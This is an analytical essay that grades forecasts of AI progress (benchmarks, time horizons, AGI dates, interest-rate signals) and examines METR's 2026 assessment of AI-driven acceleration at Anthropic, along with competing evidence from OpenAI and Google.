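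Late in 2025, the median expert predicted that the best model would solve 14% of the hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The forecast was clearly too low, but a reader pointed out that the hard set had only 15 problems. Earlier models had together solved three of them, and GPT-5.2 solved five. A gain of two problems is weak evidence that the experts' forecast was four or five years too slow.

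Their forecasts of time horizons are more revealing. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the panel predicted the length of the longest software task that AI would complete 80% of the time. That length was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. This implies a doubling about every seven months, which matches the older and slower of the two trends. On 8 May, METR already published a result of 3.1 hours.

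The median expert also expected AI to reach eight hours by 2030. Getting from 1.5 hours to 3.4 takes about 1.2 doublings, and so does getting from 3.4 to eight, but the two median answers imply that the first increase would take about eight months and the second three or four years. A few experts may have had good reasons to expect a sudden slowdown, and the two medians may come from different people. But many may also have followed the trend for the near date and relied on a general feeling that 2030 is soon for the later one. The superforecasters expected eight hours by 2028.

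Comparing the panel's forecasts by employer might show whether working at an AI company affects them. Murphy and colleagues compared computer scientists, economists, people in industry and people in policy, and found small differences that were rarely statistically significant. This is some evidence against a strong effect of self-interest. But "industry" includes many people who don't work for the companies that build the leading models, and the panelists who do may be unusually willing to spend 44 minutes on a survey. No published study seems to compare forecasts by employer, so it isn't known whether an OpenAI engineer and a professor would answer the same question differently.

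### Dates for human-level AI

It is too early to grade forecasts of human-level AI, but we can check them for consistency. The best-known ones come from a survey of AI researchers conducted in 2016, 2022 and 2023 (AI Impacts, 2024). In the first two surveys, researchers predicted that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by around 2060. In the third, a year later, the date was 2047. The release of ChatGPT between the last two surveys probably contributed a lot to the change.

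Sarma and colleagues also cite a much later date, 2116, for the full automation of labour. Slow adoption can't explain the gap, because respondents were told to think only about feasibility for both questions. Machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, so the two dates should be nearly the same. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from asking about occupations instead of tasks.

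The survey also asked for dates in two ways. Some people named the year in which the probability would reach 50%, and others gave the probability for a fixed number of years ahead. The second group's answers consistently implied later dates. Citing either 2047 or 2116 as the experts' view therefore means choosing one wording among several.

The current panel has also had trouble with wording. It asked experts what share of panelists would say in 2030 that progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. The average answer for "rapid" was 23%, which the Forecasting Research Institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But if every expert were certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" and the rest "moderate", the average would still be 23%, even though no expert would see any chance of the panel as a whole calling progress rapid. The institute corrected the report after readers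 explained the error in comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

In the spring of 2026 the panel's experts gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, their median date is 2050, with a 25% chance that it comes by 2039. The definition is demanding, since the system has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation and cost no more than five times as much as a person. This definition explains some of the gap between 2050 and the dates insiders give, though probably not most of it.

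Forecasters also tend to be too sure of their answers. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who now works at Anthropic, asked readers to answer questions about AI's future with ranges, and found that the ranges were too narrow. If people give ranges that they are 90% sure contain the answer, about one answer in ten should fall outside.

The MATH forecasts are a small example of this. Steinhardt and the AI experts in the 2022 tournament had almost the same central forecast for 2024, about 80%. The score they thought had only a 5% chance of being exceeded was 97.5% for Steinhardt and 95% for the experts. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* reports that a year later, forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of exceeding Steinhardt's limit at 7% and the experts' at 15%. Steinhardt thinks he did better mainly because he had practised calibration.

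### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Its lead author, Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI a year earlier, and his co-authors included the forecaster Eli Lifland, so the group is harder to class as insiders or outsiders than anyone else discussed here.

In February 2026 the authors graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. They found that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule, but that progress on quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. For example, they had expected AI to score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but according to Epoch AI the best score at the end of the year was 80.9%.

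That is a good result for such a specific forecast, but it could mislead. The authors chose the predictions, decided how to combine them and graded the results themselves. They also wrote a scenario, which isn't the same as a central forecast. Lifland's own median date for AGI was around 2031 at one point, and Kokotajlo has since changed his dates.

More importantly, the graded predictions, which covered 2025, mostly extended existing trends, and people who expect AGI decades from now could have made them too. *AI 2027* differs from those people's forecasts in claiming that AI will then speed up AI research enormously. It predicts that AI will outperform the best human programmers by March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, this would take 35 months, until about March 2028. But that calculation assumes a constant pace, while the scenario's main claim is that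 progress will accelerate. If AI speeds up research less than the scenario predicts, the delay will grow, and if it speeds up research more, progress could catch up with the scenario.

Publishing forecasts in advance is still far better than not publishing them. In *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the AI Futures Project says it found this useful in 2025 and invites readers to do the same for 2026.

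### Sceptics with deadlines

Many sceptical claims are as hard to grade as Wang's "Superintelligence is arriving". Marcus published the essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022. GPT-4 came out a year later and was much better than its predecessors, but he could reply that he meant a wall in reliability, which is still a problem.

He has also made predictions with deadlines. In August 2024 he wrote that the generative AI bubble would probably collapse financially before the end of the year. It didn't, and revenue has grown many times over since. His predictions for 2025 were more accurate. He said there would be no AGI that year and no reliable cure for models making things up, and that agents would be heavily hyped but far from dependable, except perhaps in very narrow uses. All three were roughly right, though one exception, programming, is hard to call very narrow. His bet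 with Brundage on what AI can do by the end of 2027 will be a better test because they agreed on the tasks beforehand.

LeCun made one unusually clear prediction on a podcast in January 2022. He believed that no text explained what happens to an object on a table when someone pushes the table, and that even a "GPT-5000" would therefore never learn it from text. Within about a year, chatbots could correctly say what happens.

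He has also argued that language models can't produce long correct answers because they write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. If each token has a probability e of going wrong, an answer of n tokens is right with probability:

(1 − e)ⁿ

If e is 1%, an answer of 100 tokens would be right 37% of the time, and an answer of 1,000 tokens almost never. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that errors are independent and that a model can't notice and fix its mistakes. Models that work for hours on a program write and repair their code, and their time horizons have kept growing. In January 2025 LeCun said that within five years nobody in their right mind would use these models as the central component of an AI system. That period ends in January 2030, but so far companies are using the models more each year.

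The economist Caplan, who took the optimistic side of the bet about the end of the world, was on the losing side of one about AI's performance on his own exams. After ChatGPT got a D on his economics midterm in January 2023, he bet that no AI would be getting consistent A grades on such exams by January 2029. About two months later he gave GPT-4 an A.

Other sceptics have done well by being specific. On 1 January 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and he has graded them every January since. Many give both a year before which something won't happen and a year by which it will, so he can be wrong by being too pessimistic or too optimistic. This format suits predictions about deployment, and his were much more realistic than Musk's.

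### Interest rates as a forecast

Investors lose money if they are wrong, so market prices could be a better forecast than anyone's statements. In 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued that real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, should rise if investors expect AI to transform the economy. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to die. In a standard model the real rate is roughly:

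r = ρ + γg + δ

Here ρ is how impatient people are, g is the expected growth of consumption, γ is how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer, and δ is the yearly probability of extinction. With ρ at 1%, γ at 1, growth of 2% and δ at 0, the rate is 3%. It rises to 11% if people expect growth of 10%, and to 8% if they expect 2% growth but a 5% chance of extinction every year.

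Long-term real rates in the United States were below 2% when the economists wrote. They concluded that markets were not expecting transformative AI in the next 30 years, whether it turned out well or badly. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi later found that long-term bond yields tended to fall after major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. In the standard economic model, this would mean that investors had come to see very fast growth or extinction as less likely.

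There are good reasons to doubt that bond prices contain much information about AI. Suppose a fund manager is sure that interest rates will jump in 2032, when other investors realize that transformative AI is coming. She can bet against long-term bonds now, but she might have to pay for the position for six years, and her clients could leave before it makes money. She would never collect if AI killed everyone, and if it made everyone rich, her winnings would matter less to her than her losses would have if she had been wrong. Few investors would put enough money into such a trade to move the price of government bonds.

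Interest rates also depend on government debt, central banks and inflation. And people may save more if they expect AI to take their jobs, which would push rates down even if the economy grew very fast. Low rates are therefore decent evidence that most investors don't expect an imminent transformation, though those investors may not have studied the question. High share prices don't prove that investors expect one either, because an AI company could be worth a lot just by selling useful software.

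### Do the misses carry over to longer forecasts?

Correcting the experts' date for AGI by the amount they have underestimated benchmarks assumes that they have underestimated progress on everything else AGI requires by the same amount. If they have, and progress is twice as fast as they think, the 24 years between 2026 and 2050 become 12, and the corrected date is 2038. But if half of the 24 years is an allowance for things that benchmarks don't measure, such as reliability in messy work, and the experts are right about that half, only the other 12 years shrink to six, and the corrected date is 2044.

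The records give little support for correcting all predictions in the same way. People in the 2025 survey were about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on public concern. Those who expected human-level AI by 2030 were slightly less accurate about 2025 than those who expected it later, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. People can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about what those scores imply for when human-level AI will arrive.

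The 2022 tournament supports the same conclusion. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on short-range questions and their estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100. We therefore can't use the grades so far to tell whether people who are very worried are more likely to be right than people who aren't.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) contrasts Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance of human extinction in the next few decades with its panel's estimate of a 2% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050. Amodei actually told Axios there was a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly", which covers more than extinction. Even so, no adjustment based on MATH or the Olympiad could close the gap between the two estimates.

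The experts' forecasts have moved a little towards the insiders'. The panel rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. If forecasters keep revising in the same direction, they could have predicted the revisions and should have made them earlier. One small rise doesn't establish such a pattern, but forecasts in the AI Impacts surveys moved the same way.

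### Caution and calibration

A forecaster who says 5% when the right answer is 30% is as badly calibrated as one who says 55%, though people often treat the more cautious forecast as the more responsible one. Which error does more harm depends on what the listener is deciding. A government that underestimates progress will be unprepared, and an investor who overestimates it may lose money.

Suppose a sceptic gives every bold prediction about AI a 5% chance of coming true, and an enthusiast gives each one 90%. If 30 out of 100 come true, the sceptic's Brier score is 0.27 and the enthusiast's is 0.57 (lower is better). Someone who said 30% every time would score 0.21 and beat them both. If 60 come true, the sceptic scores 0.54 and the enthusiast 0.33. Neither the sceptic nor the enthusiast distinguishes predictions that will come true from those that won't, so their ranking depends only on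 how many come true.

The choice of questions also affected how well the simple rules did in the 2022 tournament. Assuming that nothing would change worked well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A forecaster who applied the same rule to the Mathematical Olympiad would have given an AI no chance of winning a gold medal.

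## What do data from inside the companies show?

Most of the forecasts that insiders and outsiders disagree about can't be checked for years. But insiders also say that AI is already speeding up AI research, and outsiders can check that claim now.

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the most thorough check so far. OpenAI and Google have also released figures on how well AI agents do their staff's work, and those figures at first seem to contradict METR's.

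### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It held about fifteen interviews and gave Anthropic a report of roughly 100 pages. Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of the data it could see, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures for computing power and headcount, staff surveys, the company's spending on AI agents over time, and data on how much more efficient its training had become.

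Anthropic kept particularly sensitive topics out of the interviews and in a few cases held back relevant information. METR also relied heavily on two Anthropic researchers who collected data, did analysis and gave feedback. METR believes these two know more about measuring this acceleration than anyone else at the company. That was a good reason to work with them, but they presumably had their own views about how to interpret the data.

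METR estimates that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast in October 2026 as they were from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate applies only to well-specified tasks. METR was less sure about broader and vaguer ones, according to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's summary.

### Comparing two rates

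The main public evidence is Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called AECI. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, couldn't get a clear explanation of how the two indexes differ. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, he guesses that Anthropic's contains more coding and agent tasks, and that difficult maths counts for more in Epoch's. If so, Anthropic's index is closer to the daily work of AI research, but it gives extra weight to the skills that Lambert thinks have misled researchers.

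METR compared how fast the index rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The interval extends further above 1.9 than below it, a pattern that uncertainty about the earlier rate can produce. Suppose a company's scores rose by 10 points a year before the change and by 19 points a year afterwards, a ratio of 1.9. If the true earlier rate could be anything from 7 to 13 points, the ratio could be as low as 19/13, about 1.5, or as high as 19/7, about 2.7.

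NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes a simpler version of the finding, that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as it did between October 2023 and October 2025.

The confidence interval covers noise in the data under one method of analysis. The result changed a good deal when METR tried other methods and other sets of models. The table combines figures from Bot Mutiny and Infobae.

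| Basis of the estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, in the company's own document on Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| Anthropic's models, including newer unreleased ones | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of doing the same analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 (1.3 to 3) |

A speed-up of 1.1 would leave hardly any acceleration to explain. The estimate can depend heavily on the date chosen for the bend in the trend. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* looked at the jump in the index with Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026, when estimates of the speed-up ranged from 1.86 to 4.28 depending on that date. Few models had come out after the bend by then, and one strong model can greatly change the slope of a trend line fitted to so few points.

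METR had more models to work with by the autumn. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased ones, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz points out that with only the public models, someone could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that progress then returned to its old rate. The internal models make that argument hard to defend. Insiders often say that private data changes the answer, and here it did, although outsiders can't run those models and check the scores.

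The estimate of 1.4 for all developers is the best reason to doubt that the whole industry has doubled its speed. METR says the gap between 1.4 and 1.9 may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The writer Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, thinks much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. In the invented example, if the company improved by 10 points a year before October 2025 because it was behind, and the normal rate was 13.6, its later rate of 19 would be only 1.4 times normal.

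OpenAI's in-house index has risen only about 1.2 times as fast as Epoch's, which fits the lower figure better. But METR's estimate for all developers presumably leaves out the other companies' unreleased models, so it could be too low. A doubling at Anthropic is therefore well supported but not certain, and showing a doubling at every company would require much better evidence.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

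METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic is improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before, AI would account for 0.72 of the extra 0.9. Without AI's added contribution, Anthropic would still be improving them about 1.2 times as fast as before.

The guess relies partly on a process of elimination. METR had thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, because research tends to have diminishing returns and AI progress has depended on ever more computing power. To speed up anyway, a company would probably need a remarkable increase in something else. METR is confident that the computing power Anthropic uses to train models had not begun to grow faster. Staff interviews and surveys were consistent with AI doubling the pace. That makes AI the obvious candidate, though METR thinks other causes probably played a large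 role in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since.

A process of elimination only works if nobody has overlooked another cause. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano have proposed one, which is faster growth in spending and other inputs. According to Naam's account of their analysis, this growth appears to explain much of the acceleration, and how much came from AI is still unclear.

This may not contradict METR. A company whose training compute grows at the usual rate can still spend much more on experiments, data and researchers, and Anthropic's revenue rose fast enough in 2026 for it to afford that. Part of the extra money also pays to run AI agents, which an economist could count as spending while METR counts it as AI. To separate the explanations, someone would have to know what research would have cost, and how fast it would have gone, if Anthropic had spent the agents' share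 on people instead. METR saw some of the relevant figures, but they aren't public.

Anthropic has a more direct measure of how much research AI does. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it said that, as of August, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February. Humans still supervise this work, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings. A model might overrate work done by another version of itself, so the change over six months is more informative than the level, provided the raters and the rules stayed the same.

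The 26% figure is compatible with what staff told METR, that AI mostly assists them, if the work Claude leads is mainly routine tasks that humans still choose and check. The figure doesn't measure how much Claude contributes to progress, because a laboratory could automate many small tasks and still lack the idea it needs to improve its next model.

Mowshowitz passes on an estimate by Todd, based on Anthropic's internal data, that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could be near full automation by the end of that year. Any extrapolation from the index depends heavily on the curve chosen. Suppose the share was 1% in February and 26% in August. If it keeps rising by 25 points every six months, it will pass half in February 2027 and reach 100% about a year later. On a standard S-shaped curve through the same two readings, it will be at 92% in February 2027. Both curves also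 assume that the remaining work is no harder to automate than the work Claude has taken over so far, and Lambert and Clark disagree about that.

### Why staff report a twelvefold gain

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express notes that this was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. If the models are improving only about twice as fast as before, the staff may seem to be exaggerating sixfold.

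But a company's progress can speed up only modestly even when its researchers accurately report large gains in their own productivity. By Amdahl's law, the parts of the work that don't get faster limit the overall gain. Experiments, for example, take as long to run as before unless the company buys more chips.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, calculated how large this effect might be in a July 2026 note. (The conclusions are his own, some colleagues disagree with them, and Claude checked the mathematics but no second human did.) He started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He then used a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard way for economists to combine different kinds of input:

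research output = code^β × other work^(1−β)

Here β is the share of time a researcher spent on coding before AI. If that share is one half and AI helps with nothing else, writing eight times as much code multiplies the researcher's output by 8^0.5, or about 2.83.

The next step goes from the researcher to the company. Kwa borrows a rough formula from Greenblatt:

speed of research = researcher output^0.55 × computing power^0.45

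If computing power stays constant, a researcher who produces 2.83 times as much speeds up research by a factor of 2.83^0.55, or about 1.77, so eight times as much code makes research less than twice as fast.

Kwa's formula assumes a particular relationship between coding and other work, but he tried several others and the estimated gain in a researcher's total output hardly changed. If the two kinds of work depend heavily on each other, researchers will spend less of their time coding once it gets easy. An eightfold increase in code then means that AI has made each hour of coding about 23 times as productive, and total output rises by a factor of 2.75. If code can replace most other work, researchers will spend nearly all their time on it. The same eightfold increase then means that each hour is only 4.2 times as productive, and total output rises by a factor of 3.07.

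That stability is partly luck, since it holds when the increase in code is close to e² (about 7.4), as an eightfold increase is. With the 45-fold increase in Anthropic's prospectus, the same equations give a gain of 6.7 under Cobb-Douglas but only 3.7 if code and other work depend heavily on each other. As AI-written code gets cheaper, its volume becomes a worse guide to how much research gets done.

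Even the eightfold figure may be too high. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote more lines per task when they could use AI, and Kwa's rough central estimate is 1.83 times as many. If Anthropic's code is longer by the same factor, the real increase is about 4.4-fold. In a version of the model where AI helps most with unimportant code, a researcher's output then rises by a factor of only 1.8 to 2.1. Kwa also allows for barely useful code, such as a tool at METR that draws a diagram of the dependencies between a project's tasks, and for the possibility that some people write more code because doing it with AI is fun. His final estimate is that coding agents alone raise a researcher's output by a factor of about 2.5.

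We can apply the same formula to the polls. If researchers really were 12 times as productive, research would speed up by a factor of 12^0.55, or about 3.9, with computing power unchanged. This is still well above 2, but it reduces the apparent exaggeration from a factor of six to about two.

Timing may explain some of the remaining difference. The 12-fold figure is from October and concerns the newest internal model, but staff built the models in METR's index over the preceding months, with older tools. An Anthropic survey in March 2026, which Kwa cites, found a median self-reported gain of 4-fold, and the earlier Slack figure must have been about 6-fold. The formula converts these to 2.1 and 2.7, close to what METR found.

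The agreement is limited evidence, because the exponents are guesses and self-reports have misled before. METR gave the Slack polls little weight partly because people had put little effort into their answers. The people who use the strongest model may also be those it helps most. But the comparison does imply that if the 12-fold gain is real and widespread, Anthropic's models should soon improve noticeably faster than twice the old rate. If the index instead keeps rising at its present pace, the October answers were inflated.

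The polls and the index also use different baselines. Staff compared themselves with a colleague who has no AI, while METR compared the company with its own progress in 2024 and 2025, when researchers already had some help from AI. So AI's total benefit is somewhat larger than an acceleration of 2 implies.

### Sixteen minutes at OpenAI, nine at Google

Naam bases his case for slower progress on data from real work. In September 2026 OpenAI published its agents' monthly success rates from January to July on internal tasks of different lengths. Google DeepMind released a similar chart, covering only one period, with its Gemini Argon model. In November OpenAI published an update with a longer series and a revised method.

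Naam calculates from these data that OpenAI's agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take people about 16 minutes, and Google's on tasks that take about nine. He had already raised OpenAI's number to allow for unclear instructions, unsolvable tasks and faulty tools.

Forecasters who work from benchmarks estimate far longer time horizons than those found in company data. They often use the rule of thumb that the 80% time horizon doubles with every five points on Epoch's index. By that rule, the expected horizon is roughly nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times the one found inside the company, and about six hours for Google, 41 times the one found there. Todd used Anthropic's index to estimate that the most powerful models could complete tasks that take 30 to 40 hours. The horizon in the original *AI 2027* scenario is more than 100 times as long as the one Naam finds in real work.

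Some of this gap was expected. METR's horizons measure how long a task takes a generally skilled programmer, but a specialist who knows the project can be up to ten times faster. OpenAI's researchers are specialists in their own code, so dividing the factor of 33 by 10 leaves an unexplained factor of about three. At one doubling every four months, that factor amounts to a lag of less than seven months.

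The nine-hour figure is also extrapolated from the index. The longest 80% horizon METR had published by May was 3.1 hours. That is about 12 times OpenAI's 16 minutes, close to the tenfold difference METR allowed for. OpenAI's newest agents are probably stronger than the model behind that result, so the true gap is probably wider than 12-fold, but the comparison shows that part of Naam's factor of 33 comes from the forecasters' rule of thumb.

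Naam's claim that the gap is growing would be more serious if true. He says that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than either *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's trend would predict.

Five months is a short time in which to measure growth, though, and OpenAI paused some of its training and other work during them. Its researchers may also have changed what they asked the agents to do. Here is an invented example:

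- In June, 80% of the half-hour tasks are routine and agents succeed on 90% of them. They succeed on 40% of the hard ones. The overall success rate is 80%.
- By October, agents have improved to 95% on routine tasks and 55% on hard ones. But researchers now trust them with more, so half the tasks are hard, and the overall rate falls to 75%.

The agents got better at both kinds of task while the internal figure got worse. A fixed benchmark avoids this problem because the tasks stay the same, but it leaves out much of the messy work in real research.

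A horizon for unaided work also leaves out how much an agent can help a person. Suppose a task takes a researcher four hours, and an agent gets it right half the time. She spends half an hour on instructions and checking, then does the task by hand if the agent failed. On average she needs 0.5 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.5 hours, so she works 1.6 times as fast, even though the agent is well below 80% reliable on tasks of that length. In this way, an agent with a 16-minute horizon can speed up a laboratory considerably, which fits what Anthropic's researchers told METR about using AI as an assistant.

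Naam's figures and METR's can therefore both be right. They concern different companies, and an agent that can't work alone for half an hour may still double the pace of research. Naam's evidence does count against predictions that depend on agents working alone, such as OpenAI's goal of an automated researcher by March 2028. An agent that succeeds on its own only at 16-minute tasks is far from that goal, even if human researchers already find it extremely useful.

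According to uncutnews.ch, METR warns that it may have overestimated the acceleration because the index focuses on tasks that are easy to verify, and because Anthropic's early growth may have been unusually slow. METR adds that its estimate could also be too low, because some growth rates seem to have risen further very recently and the index has at times risen more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

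### How far can outsiders trust the audit?

In the worked example, an audit's value depended mostly on how often auditors confirm false claims. Nobody has measured that rate for METR, but some things are known about its incentives and conduct.

METR is funded by donations and doesn't take payment for its evaluations. But KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that AI companies give it access and free tokens for using their models. Access probably matters more, because METR can't do this kind of work without an invitation, and a company that dislikes one report can refuse to allow another.

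METR also has personal ties to people from OpenAI. Its founder, Beth Barnes, used to work there, and METR began as part of a research centre that Christiano founded. AI safety is a small field in which people often know each other, so evaluators may share assumptions with the researchers they interview, including about how quickly AI will improve. These personal ties aren't evidence of favouritism towards Anthropic.

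METR has been willing to contradict Anthropic, its host. In its May 2026 review of Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) objected to the staff survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and said the results were little evidence about the overall risk. In November, the month Anthropic sold shares to the public, METR said that the company's public August report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as KSL quotes it. An evaluator trying to please Anthropic would have been unlikely to say that then.

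METR's team had expected much less acceleration, which also makes the finding more credible, because they are less likely to have stopped looking too soon after finding what they hoped for. Mowshowitz is more critical, concluding that anyone who changed their mind much because of the report had been making a mistake before. Both points can be true. But the team's surprise doesn't rule out a fault in the index itself, because Anthropic built it and supplied the scores.

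Most of the METR staff on the project believe the estimate of about 2, but some still disagree. NDTV mentions internal disagreements and uncertainty.

The redactions are a bigger problem for outsiders because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose this and to say whether its findings depended on the missing evidence. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

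McCandlish defended the redactions partly on safety grounds, saying that helping other companies go faster would increase the danger that METR worries about. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and said Anthropic was still weighing the trade-off, according to ETV Bharat. His safety argument is reasonable, because the methods would be very valuable to a competitor if AI really is making research twice as fast. But Anthropic also profits from keeping them secret, so outsiders can't tell how much the decision was about safety and how much it was about profit.

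Naam calls the redactions irresponsible for a company that says its AI may soon double the pace of its progress, and cites OpenAI's internal data as the standard to follow. He has a point, because almost nobody can argue about the evidence behind METR's 80%, whereas OpenAI's 16 minutes are now open to public debate. Mowshowitz would like Congress to see the full report and supports journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

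He also thinks METR is hinting that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. He may be right, but METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to fit it together. The redacted evidence therefore shouldn't change a reader's view much in either direction.

The redactions weaken some of METR's conclusions more than others. The public report still shows the rise in the index, including the unreleased models, so critics can dispute the date of the bend or the choice of baseline. Readers have to take the 80% attribution largely on trust. METR's conclusion about the next 12 months is the least secure. It saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power over that period, but its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several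 times as more information came in, and it says it isn't confident in the result. Anthropic also redacted the analysis behind this conclusion.

McCandlish promised a further report "in the coming weeks", with Anthropic's own analysis of how fast its AI is progressing and how the company measures up to its safety policy. Economists such as Imas and Garicano could test METR's guess about the share due to AI if Anthropic split the extra spending into separate figures for experiments, staff and AI agents. But McCandlish's defence of the redactions suggests that this is the kind of detail Anthropic is least likely to publish.

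## What evidence would tell the explanations apart?

More data from Anthropic would help outsiders judge how fast its models are improving, but not why its leaders expect what they do. An insider's prediction may be right, honestly mistaken, biased by self-interest or knowingly overstated. An observer would expect to find different evidence for each.

### Five observations

| Observation | Right | Honest misjudgement | Motivated reasoning | Knowing overstatement | What it tests |
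|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts made in private or under legal liability | Same as in public | Same as in public | Same as in public | Slower than in public | Sincerity |
| Forecasts by people with similar knowledge and no stake | Similar | Similar, with the same mistake | Slower | Slower | Effect of interests |
| Errors after clear feedback | Small, in both directions | Shrink | Shrink slowly and stay too fast | Small where others can check, large elsewhere | Truth |
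| Response to a missed deadline | Admits it, adjusts a little | Admits it, moves later dates back | Explains it away | Redefines the goal or stops giving dates | Sincerity, weakly |
| Independent measurement | Confirms the claim | Falls short | Falls short | Falls short | Truth |

The table leaves out people who are right by luck, such as an exaggerator whose date happens to prove correct. Even with that simplification, no row separates all four explanations. Private forecasts can reveal exaggeration but not a sincere mistake. Independent measurement can reveal a mistake without showing what caused it.

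AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) provides a little evidence on private forecasts. It reports that some company researchers whom the group respects expected automated AI research sooner than the group did, and were "doubling down" both in public and in private discussions. That counts against the idea that those researchers were deliberately overstating their forecasts. But they were talking to people who publish forecasts, so they could expect their views to spread.

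The group also gave these views a little weight as evidence that they are true. It argued that if nobody at the AI companies thought they could automate coding by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some do must count in favour. This is sound, but the effect is tiny because the companies employ thousands of people, and a few of them would probably expect early automation whether or not it was near. If the chance of finding such people is 99% when automation is near and 90% when it isn't, the likelihood ratio is only 1.1.

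Feedback is more informative when a forecaster has said beforehand what fast progress would look like. Greenblatt had thought there were fairly compelling arguments that AI might reach a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, reached a little over two hours. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025), he compared this result with his earlier expectation and concluded that progress had been somewhat faster than the historical rate, but not much faster. An honest forecaster should respond like this, though it was easier for Greenblatt than for an executive because he had no AI product to defend.

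The direction of the errors matters too. If a forecaster's wrong predictions are independent and equally likely to be too fast or too slow, the chance that at least nine of ten are too fast is only about 1%. Such a record would be strong evidence of bias, but it wouldn't show whether the bias came from self-interest or from something like the planning fallacy.

Responses to missed deadlines are harder to interpret, because sincere people also dislike admitting mistakes. When Amodei called his prediction about AI-written code "absolutely true", he may have been exaggerating or thinking of the teams where it was true.

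### When should a probability change?

Forecasters also provide evidence when they revise a forecast before its deadline. Someone who gives a 60% chance that an event will happen by a fixed date, but expects to lower this to 50% next month, should say 50% now. If a forecaster is calibrated and uses all available information, the average of the probabilities they might give next month, weighted by how likely each one is, must equal today's probability. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale.

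The probability can still be more likely to fall than to rise. Clark gives a 60% chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028, including a 30% chance that it will happen in 2027. If it happens in 2027, his 60% will rise to 100%. Otherwise, if he learns nothing else, it will fall to 43%. So the figure has a 70% chance of falling, but its average is still 0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 0.43 = 0.60.

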